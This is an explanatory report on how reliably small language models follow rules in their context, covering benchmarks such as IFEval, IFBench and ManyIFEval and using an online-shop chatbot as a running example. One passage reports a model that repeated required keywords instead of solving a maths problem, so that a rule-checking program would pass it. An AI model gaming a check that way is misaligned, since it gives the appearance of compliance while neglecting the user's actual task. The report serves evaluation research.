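# How reliably small language models keep and follow rules given in their context

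## What it means for a model to follow rules in its context

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots, writing tools and automated customer services run on such programs, and organisations steer them largely with written rules such as "answer in French", "keep replies short" or "never discuss a competitor's prices". These rules are ordinary sentences in the text the model reads before it answers, and there may be nothing else in the software that enforces them. A rule, in this sense, is a requirement on the model's behaviour that is stated in the text it reads and applies until someone changes or withdraws it.

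A model follows a rule if its output meets the rule's requirements. A 40-word reply follows a 60-word limit even if the model would have written 40 words without the limit. This definition makes rule-following measurable, but a test may also count replies that would have met the requirements without the rule.

### How a model reads its rules

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. All five of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models, which anyone can download and run, have a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the context, which is all the text the model can read at that moment, including the conversation so far and the results of any tools it has used. The smaller Gemma 4 models can read 128,000 tokens at once. A page of rules and a long customer conversation fit easily within that limit,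 so when such a model breaks a rule, the rule is usually still in its context.

Developers normally put their rules in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation and sets the model's role. Gemma 4 is the first Gemma generation with built-in support for a system prompt. A test of an older Gemma model may therefore put the rules in the user's message, which is a different test from putting them in a system prompt.

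Parameters are the numbers a model uses to compute the next token from the context. Training sets their values, and the computer must hold all of them in working memory, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

A language model that has only had its first training, on large amounts of text, is as likely to continue a request as to carry it out. Instruction tuning, a second round of training on tasks described in words, teaches it to follow instructions. Kutomanov (2026) recounts two early results in *Instruction Capacity*. FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model tuned on more than 60 tasks, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 unfamiliar types of task. InstructGPT, whose training also used human ratings, had only 1.3 billion parameters, yet people preferred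 its answers to GPT-3's. The InstructGPT result is an early reason to doubt that size alone determines how well a model follows rules, although it measured people's preferences rather than how many rules the model obeyed.

Other settings can also change how the same model behaves. In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Users can switch this off in Gemma 4, but in Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, they can only turn it up or down. According to the model card on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, long reasoning can use up the available context, in which case no answer appears and a test records a wrong one. A model's score for rule-following can therefore fall even though it has broken no rule. Google DeepMind also tells developers to leave old reasoning out of the conversation history, except around tool calls, so a rule that a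 model restates in its reasoning at one turn is normally gone from there by the next.

Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, so that a model fits on a cheaper machine. Google estimates that the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 needs about 70 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 17.5 GB at 4 bits. Meta reports that its two compressed versions of Muse Glimmer lose 0.2% and 1.0% of accuracy on average over 15 benchmarks, but the loss on one skill could be larger. Small models often run in compressed form, so a study of them should state the precision it used.

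A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, its total parameters and its active parameters, because it divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. One Gemma 4 model has 25.2 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active for any one token, though the computer must still load them all. A smaller example is Trinity Nano, which has 6 billion parameters in total and 1 billion active (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual knowledge between such models, while active parameters explained 41%. This finding may not apply to how well models follow rules.

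### What counts as small

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) calls a model small if it runs fast enough for one user on a common consumer device, which in 2025 covered most models under 10 billion parameters. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets the limit at 7 billion. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets it at about 20 billion, while *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets it at a few hundred million. Some models with "Small" in their names are much larger. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and Inkling-Small has 276 billion, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*.

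In this report, a small model is an open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with up to about 10 billion parameters. Where a study uses a different cutoff, the sizes of its models appear with its results.

Companies that sell access to their own models use "small" differently, to mean the cheaper, faster models in a range, with names such as mini, nano, flash or haiku. They keep these models' parameter counts secret. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists a price and uses, including live customer support, but no size. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also describes Luna by its role, as the fast and affordable model beneath Terra and the flagship Sol. The models at the top of such ranges are frontier models, meaning the strongest available at the date of a given study.

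Results from open small models and from small-tier models cannot simply be pooled. If a small-tier model follows more rules than an open model of 8 billion parameters, it may be better trained or just several times larger. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) makes this point about comparisons of open and closed models in general, and offers a method for estimating the hidden sizes from how well a model has memorised famous books. The method gives only lower bounds. Li's estimates, which are based on knowledge of obscure facts, could be off by a factor of about three in either direction, so a model estimated at 20 billion parameters could plausibly have 7 billion or 60 billion. That is too imprecise to tell whether a small-tier model has more or fewer than 10 billion parameters.

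Even open models are hard to compare when they were released in different years. According to Li, facts take up a certain amount of storage however good the training is, but better training can fit skills such as reasoning and following instructions into fewer parameters. If so, two 8-billion-parameter models, one from 2023 and one from 2026, may differ widely in how well they follow rules. Li measured the storage of facts and relied on earlier work by others for the claim about skills. Even so, the clearest evidence on the effect of size will come from comparing models of the same family and generation.

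### Kinds of rule

One example will serve throughout. An online shop puts a language model behind its customer chat and writes six rules into the system prompt.

| No. | Rule | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for the order number and postcode, and check that they match, before discussing an order. | Ordered procedure |
| 2 | If a customer wants a refund of more than £50, pass the request to a manager and do not promise the money. | Conditional rule |
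| 3 | Use no more than 60 words in a reply. | Number |
| 4 | Never use the phrase "no problem". | Prohibition |
| 5 | Write as Robin, a courteous member of the shop's staff. | Persona |
| 6 | End each reply with the question "Anything else I can help with?" on a line of its own. | Format and wording |

These kinds of rule overlap. Rule 4 is a prohibition that also concerns wording, and rule 2 contains a prohibition that applies only under a condition. But the kinds place different demands on a model. Rule 3 requires it to control the length of a text while writing it, and rule 2 requires it to first recognise that the rule applies.

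Research has concentrated on the kinds of rules that are easiest to check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known test, IFEval, which uses 25 types of instruction, such as writing a set number of paragraphs, putting the title in double angle brackets or avoiding commas. None of the 25 sets a persona or a condition. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test, ComplexBench, which sorts instructions by how they fit together. Instructions can apply all at once, follow a sequence (like the shop's identity check), depend on a condition that selects between them (like its refund rule), or be nested inside one another.

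The choice of rules also affects the score. When Harada and colleagues extended IFEval to larger sets of rules, they kept 15 of its 25 rule types. They dropped those that were hard to combine with others and those that models almost never obeyed, such as a fixed first word for a particular paragraph. This suited their aim of isolating the effect of the number of rules, but the resulting scores only measure how well models follow rules that are fairly easy to follow.

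### How researchers check obedience

A program can check some rules consistently by counting the words in a reply, searching for a phrase or checking the last line. But Zhou and colleagues found that simple checks make errors. If a rule requires an email to end with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, an exact comparison fails because of the formatting marks. The researchers therefore report two scores. The strict score uses the reply as written, while the loose score also accepts a reply that passes once the program has removed formatting marks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The loose check also makes errors, since removing the first line can bring an overlong reply under its limit.

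A program that counts words or phrases can't check other rules, such as a rule to sound like a courteous member of staff. For these, researchers use either people, who are slow and expensive, or a judge model, which is a second language model that reads the rule and the reply and gives a verdict. To make the judge's task easier, some tests break each request into simple questions. Kutomanov cites InFoBench, which turns 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. But a judge model can still misread the rule or the reply, and Harada and colleagues found that judge models tend to pass replies that a program fails.

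In the shop example, a program can check rules 3, 4 and 6, but rule 5 needs a judge. Whether a reply follows rules 1 and 2 depends on what happened before it, so whoever checks them needs a record of the conversation and of what the assistant looked up.

### Two measures of accuracy

There are two common ways to add up the verdicts on individual rules. For *m* replies, each subject to *n* rules, let $s_{ij}$ equal 1 if reply *i* obeys rule *j* and 0 otherwise.

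Per-rule accuracy is the share of individual rules obeyed, over all rules and replies:

$$\text{per-rule accuracy} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

All-rules accuracy is the share of replies that obey every rule in force:

$$\text{all-rules accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

The product in the second formula is 1 only if every verdict is 1, so a reply that breaks even one rule fails. Zhou and colleagues call the first measure instruction-level accuracy and the second prompt-level accuracy.

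Suppose a customer has given a matching order number and postcode and now wants £80 back for a faulty kettle. The assistant replies:

> Hello, this is Robin. Thank you for confirming your details. No problem: a refund of £80 needs my manager's approval, so I have passed your request on, and you will have an answer by email tomorrow.
>
> Anything else I can help with?

The identity check came first, the request has gone to a manager, the reply has 42 words, the tone is right and the closing question is in place. The reply also contains the banned phrase. Its per-rule accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, and its all-rules accuracy is 0. (A careless program that searched only for the phrase in lower-case letters would miss the breach and award full marks on both.)

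The per-rule and all-rules scores can differ widely, so neither can replace the other. If ten replies must each follow six rules and each breaks one, they score 83% per rule and 0% for all rules. If the ten breaches are all in two of the replies, the per-rule score is still 83%, but the all-rules score is 80%. In the first IFEval results, on the strict check, GPT-4 scored 83.6% per rule and 76.9% for all rules, while Google's PaLM 2 Small scored 55.8% and 43.1%.

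Both measures give every rule the same weight. If the assistant had avoided the phrase but promised the £80, it would have received the same two scores, even though that mistake would have been much worse for the shop. Conditional rules raise another problem. If the customer had wanted only £35, the refund rule would not have applied, and a test that counted it as obeyed would have given the model undeserved credit.

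### Several questions in one

A shop owner who asks whether a model can follow rules may have any of several things in mind, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the rest. Some tests already keep them apart. AdvancedIF, another test that Kutomanov describes, has separate sets of conversations for complex requests in a single turn, for requirements that carry over many turns and for requirements in the system prompt. For the shop, the questions are these:

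- Does the assistant keep to 60 words when that is its only rule, and does it do so every time?
- Does it still keep to 60 words when the other five rules apply as well? The number of rules in force at once is the rule load.
- Does it avoid "no problem" in its thirtieth reply as it did in its first? Continued obedience as turns pass is retention.
- Can it state the word limit when asked, and does it then write 90 words anyway? Restating a rule is recall, which is distinct from obeying it.
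- Does it hold to the refund rule when a customer insists that the manager has already agreed?
- Does it check the postcode before it opens the order? Here the assistant is an agent, a model that acts over many steps by calling tools, and rules 1 and 2 form a small policy, a set of connected rules on what an agent may do and in what order. It can break such a policy while every sentence it writes to the customer is faultless.

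## Obeying a single rule, and doing so every time

IFEval is the usual starting point for measuring how often a model obeys one or a few rules in a single reply. Each of its 541 prompts combines a request with one to three rules that a program can check. A typical prompt is a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep.

Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by attaching randomly chosen rules to simple requests. They used a language model first to find and remove combinations that made no sense, then to vary the wording, and finally checked and edited every prompt by hand. Without the varied wording, a model might have scored well only because it handled one stock phrase well.

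Some faulty prompts remained. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one that required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and to use no commas. Such prompts are few, but they matter more now that the best models fail fewer than one prompt in twenty.

### Why IFEval no longer separates models well

When Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5, it obeyed every rule in 95.9% of the prompts, up from 77% for GPT-4 in 2023. Small models have closed much of the gap. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that many leading models score above 80% with as few as 2 billion parameters. In the model card for Qwen3.5 4B, Alibaba's Qwen team reports 89.8% for that model, 91.5% for the 9-billion-parameter version and 88.9% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. With 541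 prompts, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so the differences between these three scores mean little.

Pyatkin and colleagues argue that most models have also overfitted to IFEval, meaning they have learned its 25 kinds of rule rather than how to follow rules in general. Developers often generate training examples to improve rule-following, and for at least one large model, Nemotron-4 340B, they took the rules in those examples from IFEval's list.

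IFBench tests for overfitting with 300 prompts and 58 kinds of rule that IFEval lacks. One rule requires a response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires it to use every standard punctuation mark at least once. The requests come from unreleased chatbot conversations, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%.

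That drop doesn't prove overfitting by itself, because the researchers also chose challenging rules. One of their training experiments is better evidence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rules containing numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested it on numbers outside that range. It scored consistently lower than when its training had covered the tested range, so what it learned did not fully carry over to new numbers.

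### Current scores by size

*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on open models of several sizes and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model at the time. The table shows all-rules accuracy on the strict check.

| Model | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 55.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 67.1 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 81.2 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.3 | 37.0 |
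| Qwen3.5 27B | 86.9 | 43.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.2 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3 | 71.3 |

IFEval still separates the smallest models from the rest, but above 4 billion parameters the Qwen scores rise by only 6 points, compared with 16 on IFBench. Gemini leads Gemma 4 31B by 3 points on IFEval and by 23 on IFBench.

Settings can matter as much as size. Qwen's model card lists an IFBench score of 59.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model, more than twice its score in the table and well above the 27-billion-parameter model's 43.3%. The difference is probably due to reasoning mode, which Sun and colleagues turned off for the open models, while the card compares Qwen3.5 with the reasoning versions of other models. The two sources may also have scored answers differently, which could explain part of the gap.

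Further training can also make a small model better at obeying rules. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, by rewarding it whenever a program found that it had obeyed a rule. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. *STAIF* (2026) reports that another 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, trained with the later STAIF method, averaged 52.7% on IFBench, against 46.4% for Gemini 2.5. Training for these rules can therefore enable a model under 10 billion parameters to match or beat a much stronger general model on them.

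The same is true of translation rules, the main subject of Sun and colleagues' study. They gave models one rule at a time, such as to use a required term or to leave computer code untranslated. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 41%, Qwen3.5 27B 82% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%. But Hy-MT2 7B, a small model that specialises in translation, scored 90%. Sun and colleagues work at Tencent, which developed Hy-MT2, so a test by an outside group would be stronger evidence.

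### Some rules are much harder than others

An overall score can hide large differences between rules. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, measured 21 rules separately in business writing, including marketing emails and staff memos. Each of their 4,000 prompts contains between 1 and 20 rules, so the score for each rule partly reflects the effect of other rules in the same prompt. The table lists six of the rules and the share of replies that obeyed each one.

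| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep sentences to 25 words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoid certain keywords | 82% | 91% | 81% | 100% |
| Address the reader with a given placeholder | 85% | 94% | 84% | 99% |
| Keep paragraphs to 2–4 sentences | 87% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| Write lists using only dashes | 97% | 34% | 99% | 66% |
| Hit a set level of reading ease | 77% | 68% | 81% | 60% |

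Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B follow rules at almost the same rates, although the larger model has nearly nine times as many parameters. The simple average of all 21 rates is 92% for Llama 3.1 8B and 93% for both Llama 3.3 70B and Claude. On dash lists, the two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 63 points, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 31 points higher than Claude.

Despite their nearly equal averages, Claude almost never used a forbidden keyword, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 18% of replies. For the online shop, whose fourth rule bans the phrase "no problem", that difference may matter more than the averages. The scoring was also lenient, since a reply that met a rule by half or more counted as a pass.

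### The same request in ten forms

A customer can ask for the same thing in many ways, and a rule is of limited use if the model obeys it for some wordings and not for others. Reliability here means obedience across all versions of a request. Dong and colleagues measured it by writing nine variants of each IFEval prompt, three of each of the following kinds:

- **Rewording.** The request for a blog post on sleep becomes a request for "a blog-style article", still of at least 400 words.
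- **An extra requirement.** The prompt also specifies plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program does not score this addition, which is compatible with the original rule.
- **A changed detail.** The length becomes "around 450 words", and the program checks for the new number. If a rule has no adjustable detail, the task changes instead.

A language model produced the variants, and a second check, also by a language model, removed faulty ones. In a test, that check caught all but three of 3,000 deliberately faulty prompts.

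A model gets credit for a request only if it obeys the scored rules in all ten versions. If $p_{ij}$ equals 1 when the reply to version *j* of request *i* passes and 0 when it fails, the score over the 541 requests is:

$$\text{reliable@10} = \frac{1}{541}\sum_{i=1}^{541}\prod_{j=1}^{10} p_{ij}$$

The researchers tested 46 models. They also ran each original prompt ten times on four of the models, using a setting that lets the wording of responses vary, and counted the prompts that passed every time.

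| Model | Original prompt, once (%) | Original prompt, all ten runs (%) | All ten versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0 | – | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | – | 78.4 |

Qwen3 0.6B's score fell the most, by 61.8% of its original value (36 percentage points), and GPT-5's fell the least, by 18.3% (18 points). Part of this difference is expected, because a model that fails more often is more likely to fail at least once in ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success as the original prompt, GPT-5 would pass all ten versions for about 66% of requests and Qwen3 0.6B for only 0.4%. Both models did better than that, so failures cluster on certain requests, and even a very small model handles some requests dependably.

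The test still shows that trying a small model only once on each question can easily lead a shop to overrate it. Qwen3 8B is less than 5 points behind Llama 3.3 70B on the original prompts, but 12 points behind when a model must pass all ten versions of a prompt.

Larger models were generally more reliable, with exceptions. Qwen3 14B passed all ten versions more often than Qwen3 32B, although it scored lower on the original prompts. Qwen3 8B (58.8%) narrowly beat Llama 3.1 70B (57.1%), an older model that, unlike Qwen3, does not reason before it answers. The later Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, scored 71.0%.

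Reliability also depends on the kind of rule. Across six larger models, accuracy at giving the text a title fell only from 99% to 96% when all ten versions had to pass. It fell from 90% to 63% for word counts, from 94% to 70% for forbidden words and from 93% to 74% for a fixed closing phrase. The shop has rules of the last three kinds, and small models may well do worse on them. In a separate trial with Qwen3 8B, Dong and colleagues varied the requested length in steps of ten words. A change as slight as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures.

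Some personas in the system prompt also lowered reliability, by up to 8.2%. One of them made Qwen3 8B clearly less reliable but barely affected Llama 3.3 70B.

### Doing the task but ignoring the rule

A model may break a rule because it can't do what the rule requires, or because it does the task in its usual way despite the rule. To separate these causes, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models of five sizes familiar tasks with two sets of instructions. The normal instruction was to answer correctly. The unusual one was to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, to give the opposite of a text's sentiment (positive or negative), or to return twice the answer to a sum.

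The main measure counts only the questions that a model answered correctly under the normal instruction. The failure rate is the share of these questions for which the model gave the same answer after being told to do something else. The table shows the average over three wordings of each instruction.

| Task and dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: RACE-Middle | 96% | 98% | 81% | 25% | 4% |
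| Multiple choice: ARC-Challenge | 80% | 92% | 36% | 20% | 1% |
| Multiple choice: OpenBookQA | 71% | 84% | 31% | 16% | 1% |
| Sentiment: social media and opinions | 96% | 90% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Sentiment: Rotten Tomatoes | 94% | 84% | 37% | 50% | 9% |
| Sentiment: FinancialPhraseBank | 98% | 94% | 33% | 57% | 2% |
| Maths: MAWPS | 61% | 24% | 25% | 4% | 6% |
| Maths: Calc-asdiv-a | 60% | 24% | 30% | 6% | 1% |
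| Maths: MultiArith | 61% | 22% | 20% | 5% | 18% |

The smallest model classified the sentiment of 82% to 93% of the texts correctly, so it could do the task, yet it almost always ignored the instruction to reverse its answer. Lack of skill can't explain this, because a model choosing at random between "positive" and "negative" would have failed only half the time. In the multiple-choice tasks, a random choice among four options would have failed a quarter of the time, while Qwen3.5 2B failed 84% to 98% of the time. These models strongly tended to give the usual answer even when the instruction forbade it.

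Failure rates fall strongly as models get larger, but not at every step. They rose between the 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter models on all three multiple-choice datasets, between the 4- and 9-billion models on two of the sentiment datasets, and between the 9- and 27-billion models on MultiArith. Some of these reversals depend on how the instruction is worded. On FinancialPhraseBank, the 9-billion model's failure rate averaged 57% across the three instructions, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so at least one wording must have worked far better than another.

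The maths results need more caution. Qwen3.5 0.8B solved only 9% of the MultiArith problems under the normal instruction and the 2-billion-parameter model only 6%, so their failure rates are based on only about 16 and 11 problems. The failure rate also counts only cases where the model repeats the original answer. If the answer is 12 and the model returns 19 instead of 24, it has not obeyed, but this does not count as a failure. The 2-billion-parameter model's 24% failure rate on MAWPS therefore does not mean that it doubled the other 76% of answers correctly.

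In all three tasks, the models had reasoning switched off and were told to return only the answer. In two of them, the researchers took whichever permitted answer the model scored highest, so the model could not work through the reversal in writing. The same models might do better with reasoning on. The experiment also covers only one model family and an extreme kind of rule, because few businesses would want a model to give wrong answers. But many ordinary rules also run against a model's habits. A model that tends to please customers may promise a refund even when it can correctly state that refunds need approval.

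A model can also obey its rules and neglect the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from a model that had learned to put rules first. The prompt posed a maths problem about the price of flowers and required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. Instead of solving the problem, the model repeated the highlighted keywords over and over. A program that checked only those rules could pass such a reply.

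### Rules that a model would have obeyed anyway

One IFEval prompt combines a question about who built the first artificial ice rink with a limit of fewer than 487 words. The sample reply is a name, a place and a year. It obeys the rule, but almost any sensible answer would be under the limit, so the pass is no evidence that the rule affected the reply.

The near-perfect scores in Purpura and colleagues' study may have a similar explanation. All seven models avoided contradicting themselves in at least 99% of replies, but they might well have done so without being told to. The researchers didn't test the models without the rules, so they can't tell whether the rules made a difference. Habit might also explain some of the failures, for instance if Qwen3 8B tends to write lists with a different symbol from the one required.

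*Harness-IF* (2026), a test for AI systems that write software, deals with this by labelling each rule by whether it matches the model's default behaviour, goes against it or is neutral. Farajidizaji and Raina's experiment is an extreme test of rules that go against the default, and it can reveal failures that a test of easy, habitual rules would miss.

A shop could make the same comparison itself. Suppose it runs 1,000 past customer questions through its assistant without the 60-word limit, and 900 of the replies are short enough anyway. With the limit in the system prompt, 950 are. The per-rule accuracy is 95%, but the rule has corrected only half of the 100 replies that would have been too long (assuming that it made no short reply longer). If $a_0$ is accuracy without the rule and $a_1$ accuracy with it, the share corrected is:

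$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}=\frac{0.95-0.90}{1-0.90}=0.5$$

The shop has no reason to complain about the 900 short replies, but they are poor evidence of what would happen if it cut the limit to 30 words or switched to a model that writes longer replies by default.

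## Obeying many rules at once

IFEval gives a model at most three rules per prompt. The online shop has six, and a real system prompt can contain dozens. A model that nearly always obeys each rule can still break at least one in most replies.

### How small error rates multiply

Suppose that a model obeys each rule with probability *p*, and that breaking one rule makes it neither more nor less likely to break another. The probability that it obeys all *n* rules is then:

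$$P(\text{all } n \text{ rules}) = p^n$$

| Per-rule accuracy | 6 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 35% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| 99% | 94% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

With 20 rules, lowering per-rule accuracy from 99% to 95% cuts the share of replies without a fault from 82% to 36%. If the shop wants 95% of its replies to obey all six rules, it needs a per-rule accuracy of about 99.1%.

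Real failures may not be independent. If they tend to occur in the same replies, all-rules accuracy is higher than the formula predicts. For six rules at 95% each, all-rules accuracy could range from 70% (no reply breaks more than one rule) to 95% (every faulty reply breaks all six).

Rules also differ in difficulty, so the formula becomes the product of a separate probability for each rule. The chance of obeying every rule can't be higher than the chance of obeying the hardest one. If the assistant keeps to 60 words in only half of its replies, it can obey all six rules in at most half.

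### From one rule to ten

Harada and colleagues built ManyIFEval, an extension of IFEval, to isolate the effect of the number of rules. It has 216 writing tasks, each in ten versions with 1 to 10 rules. The tasks stay the same as the rules increase, so harder tasks can't explain a lower score. The rules cover features such as keywords, length, bullet points, capital letters and commas, and a program checks all of them.

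The table shows nine of the models, in order of all-rules accuracy at ten rules.

| Model | One rule | Per rule, at ten rules | All rules, at five rules | All rules, at ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 55% | 8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 72% | 32% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95% | 75% | 40% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 74% | 37% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 63% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 57% | 21% |
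| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 72% | 48% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 98% | 90% | 78% |

All three small models do reasonably well with one rule but almost never obey ten at once. This is only partly because each added rule is another chance to fail. If Gemma 2 9B had kept its 91% accuracy per rule, it would have obeyed all ten rules in about 39% of replies. But its per-rule accuracy fell to 74% as rules were added, and 0.74 to the tenth power is about 5%, close to the 4% observed.

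Harada and colleagues tested this more carefully on six models, using a separate success rate for each kind of rule. When they multiplied the rates for rules given alone, their predictions for ten rules were off by 34 percentage points on average, but the average error was only 2 points when they used rates for the same rules measured in ten-rule prompts. Multiplication therefore works well only if the rates come from prompts with the same number of rules. If the shop tests its rules one at a time, it will overestimate how well the assistant follows them together.

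Per-rule accuracy generally fell more for weaker models as rules were added. It fell by 25 points for Gemma 2 2B and 17 for Gemma 2 9B, but by only 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Qwen2.5 72B lost 20 points and obeyed all ten rules no more often than Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5 72B scores within about 2 points of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the ordinary IFEval, but both did far better with ten rules. A good IFEval score is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a longer list of rules.

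Reasoning made a large difference. The best model, o3-mini, is a small-tier reasoning model that obeyed all ten rules in 53% of replies at its low reasoning setting and 78% at its high one. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons, scored twice as high as DeepSeek-V3, which does not. In the published example of R1's reasoning, the model goes through the rules one by one and plans how to meet each before writing. None of the small open models in the study reasoned this way, so the results may understate what newer ones can do.

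### Predicting accuracy at other loads

A shop may want to know how its assistant would cope with more rules without testing every combination. Harada and colleagues found that a simple logistic regression, fitted separately to each model, predicts this quite well. Its only input is the number of rules *n*:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n$$

*P* is all-rules accuracy, and $\beta_1$ is negative when accuracy falls with load. On combinations of rules it was not fitted to, the regression's predictions were off by an average of 4 points at five rules and 2 points at ten. About 50 tasks at each of the ten loads were enough for a stable estimate.

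Predictions for longer lists were less reliable. A regression fitted to results for one to five rules was off by 15 points on average when predicting the result for ten rules, while one fitted to results for up to nine rules was off by 3. A shop that plans to use 20 rules should therefore test at or near 20.

### A lenient judge makes the decline look smaller

Harada and colleagues also checked a set of replies twice, once with a program and once with GPT-4o as the judge. With five rules, 57.4% of replies obeyed every rule according to the program, and 81.5% according to GPT-4o. With ten rules, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%.

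The judge could have produced this gap by being only a little more lenient on each rule. If every rule had the same independent chance of passing, the judge's two scores would both correspond to a pass rate of about 96% per rule, while the program's would correspond to 89% with five rules and 86% with ten. With ten rules, that 10-point error per rule is enough to triple the score for obeying all of them. The judge's per-rule rate also stayed level while actual obedience fell, so its scores hid much of the effect that the test was meant to measure.

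### Why the choice of rules matters

Harada and colleagues' second test, StyleMBPP, asks models to write short Python programs that follow one to six style rules. GPT-4o obeyed all six in 68% of programs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 1%. Most of the difference came from one rule, which limits lines to 79 characters. Claude obeyed it in 97% of programs when it was the only rule and in 2% when there were five others.

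The small models had trouble with a different rule, which requires an indent of exactly two spaces. Python programmers normally use four, so this may be another case of habit overriding a rule. With five rules, Gemma 2 2B still obeyed all of them in 21% of programs, ahead of DeepSeek-V3 (18%), Qwen2.5 72B (13%) and Gemma 2 9B (0%). With six rules, none of these models obeyed all of them in more than 11% of programs.

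Kutomanov objects that tests of this kind can't separate a model's limits from the growing difficulty of the task. All the rules apply to the same text, so each new one leaves fewer acceptable answers. For example, if a program has a limit on line length, also requiring a licence notice and a description of every function adds lines that could be too long. This objection matters a good deal for claims that a model can hold only a certain number of rules, but less for a shop that only wants to know how many replies will be faultless, since its own rules also apply to the same text.

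Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested whether failures are independent. The study gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules drawn from 36 kinds, and used a program to check them. For each pair of rules, Vasileva calculated how strongly failures went together, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always fail together. The average was 0.067. The few strong connections, of around 0.5, were mostly between rules that depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences.

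Averaged over all the models, per-rule accuracy at a load of *k* rules closely followed this formula:

$$\text{per-rule accuracy} = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each extra rule lowered accuracy on all the rules by about 8% of its previous value. At eight rules, the models obeyed 41% of individual rules and all eight in 5.7% of replies. These averages are compatible with each model obeying each rule independently of the others. Raising 0.41 to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, but this calculation isn't valid for an average over very different models. For example, if one model obeys 90% of its rules and another 10%, their average is 50%, which would predict 0.4% for eight rules. Yet the first model alone would obey all eight in 43% of its replies.

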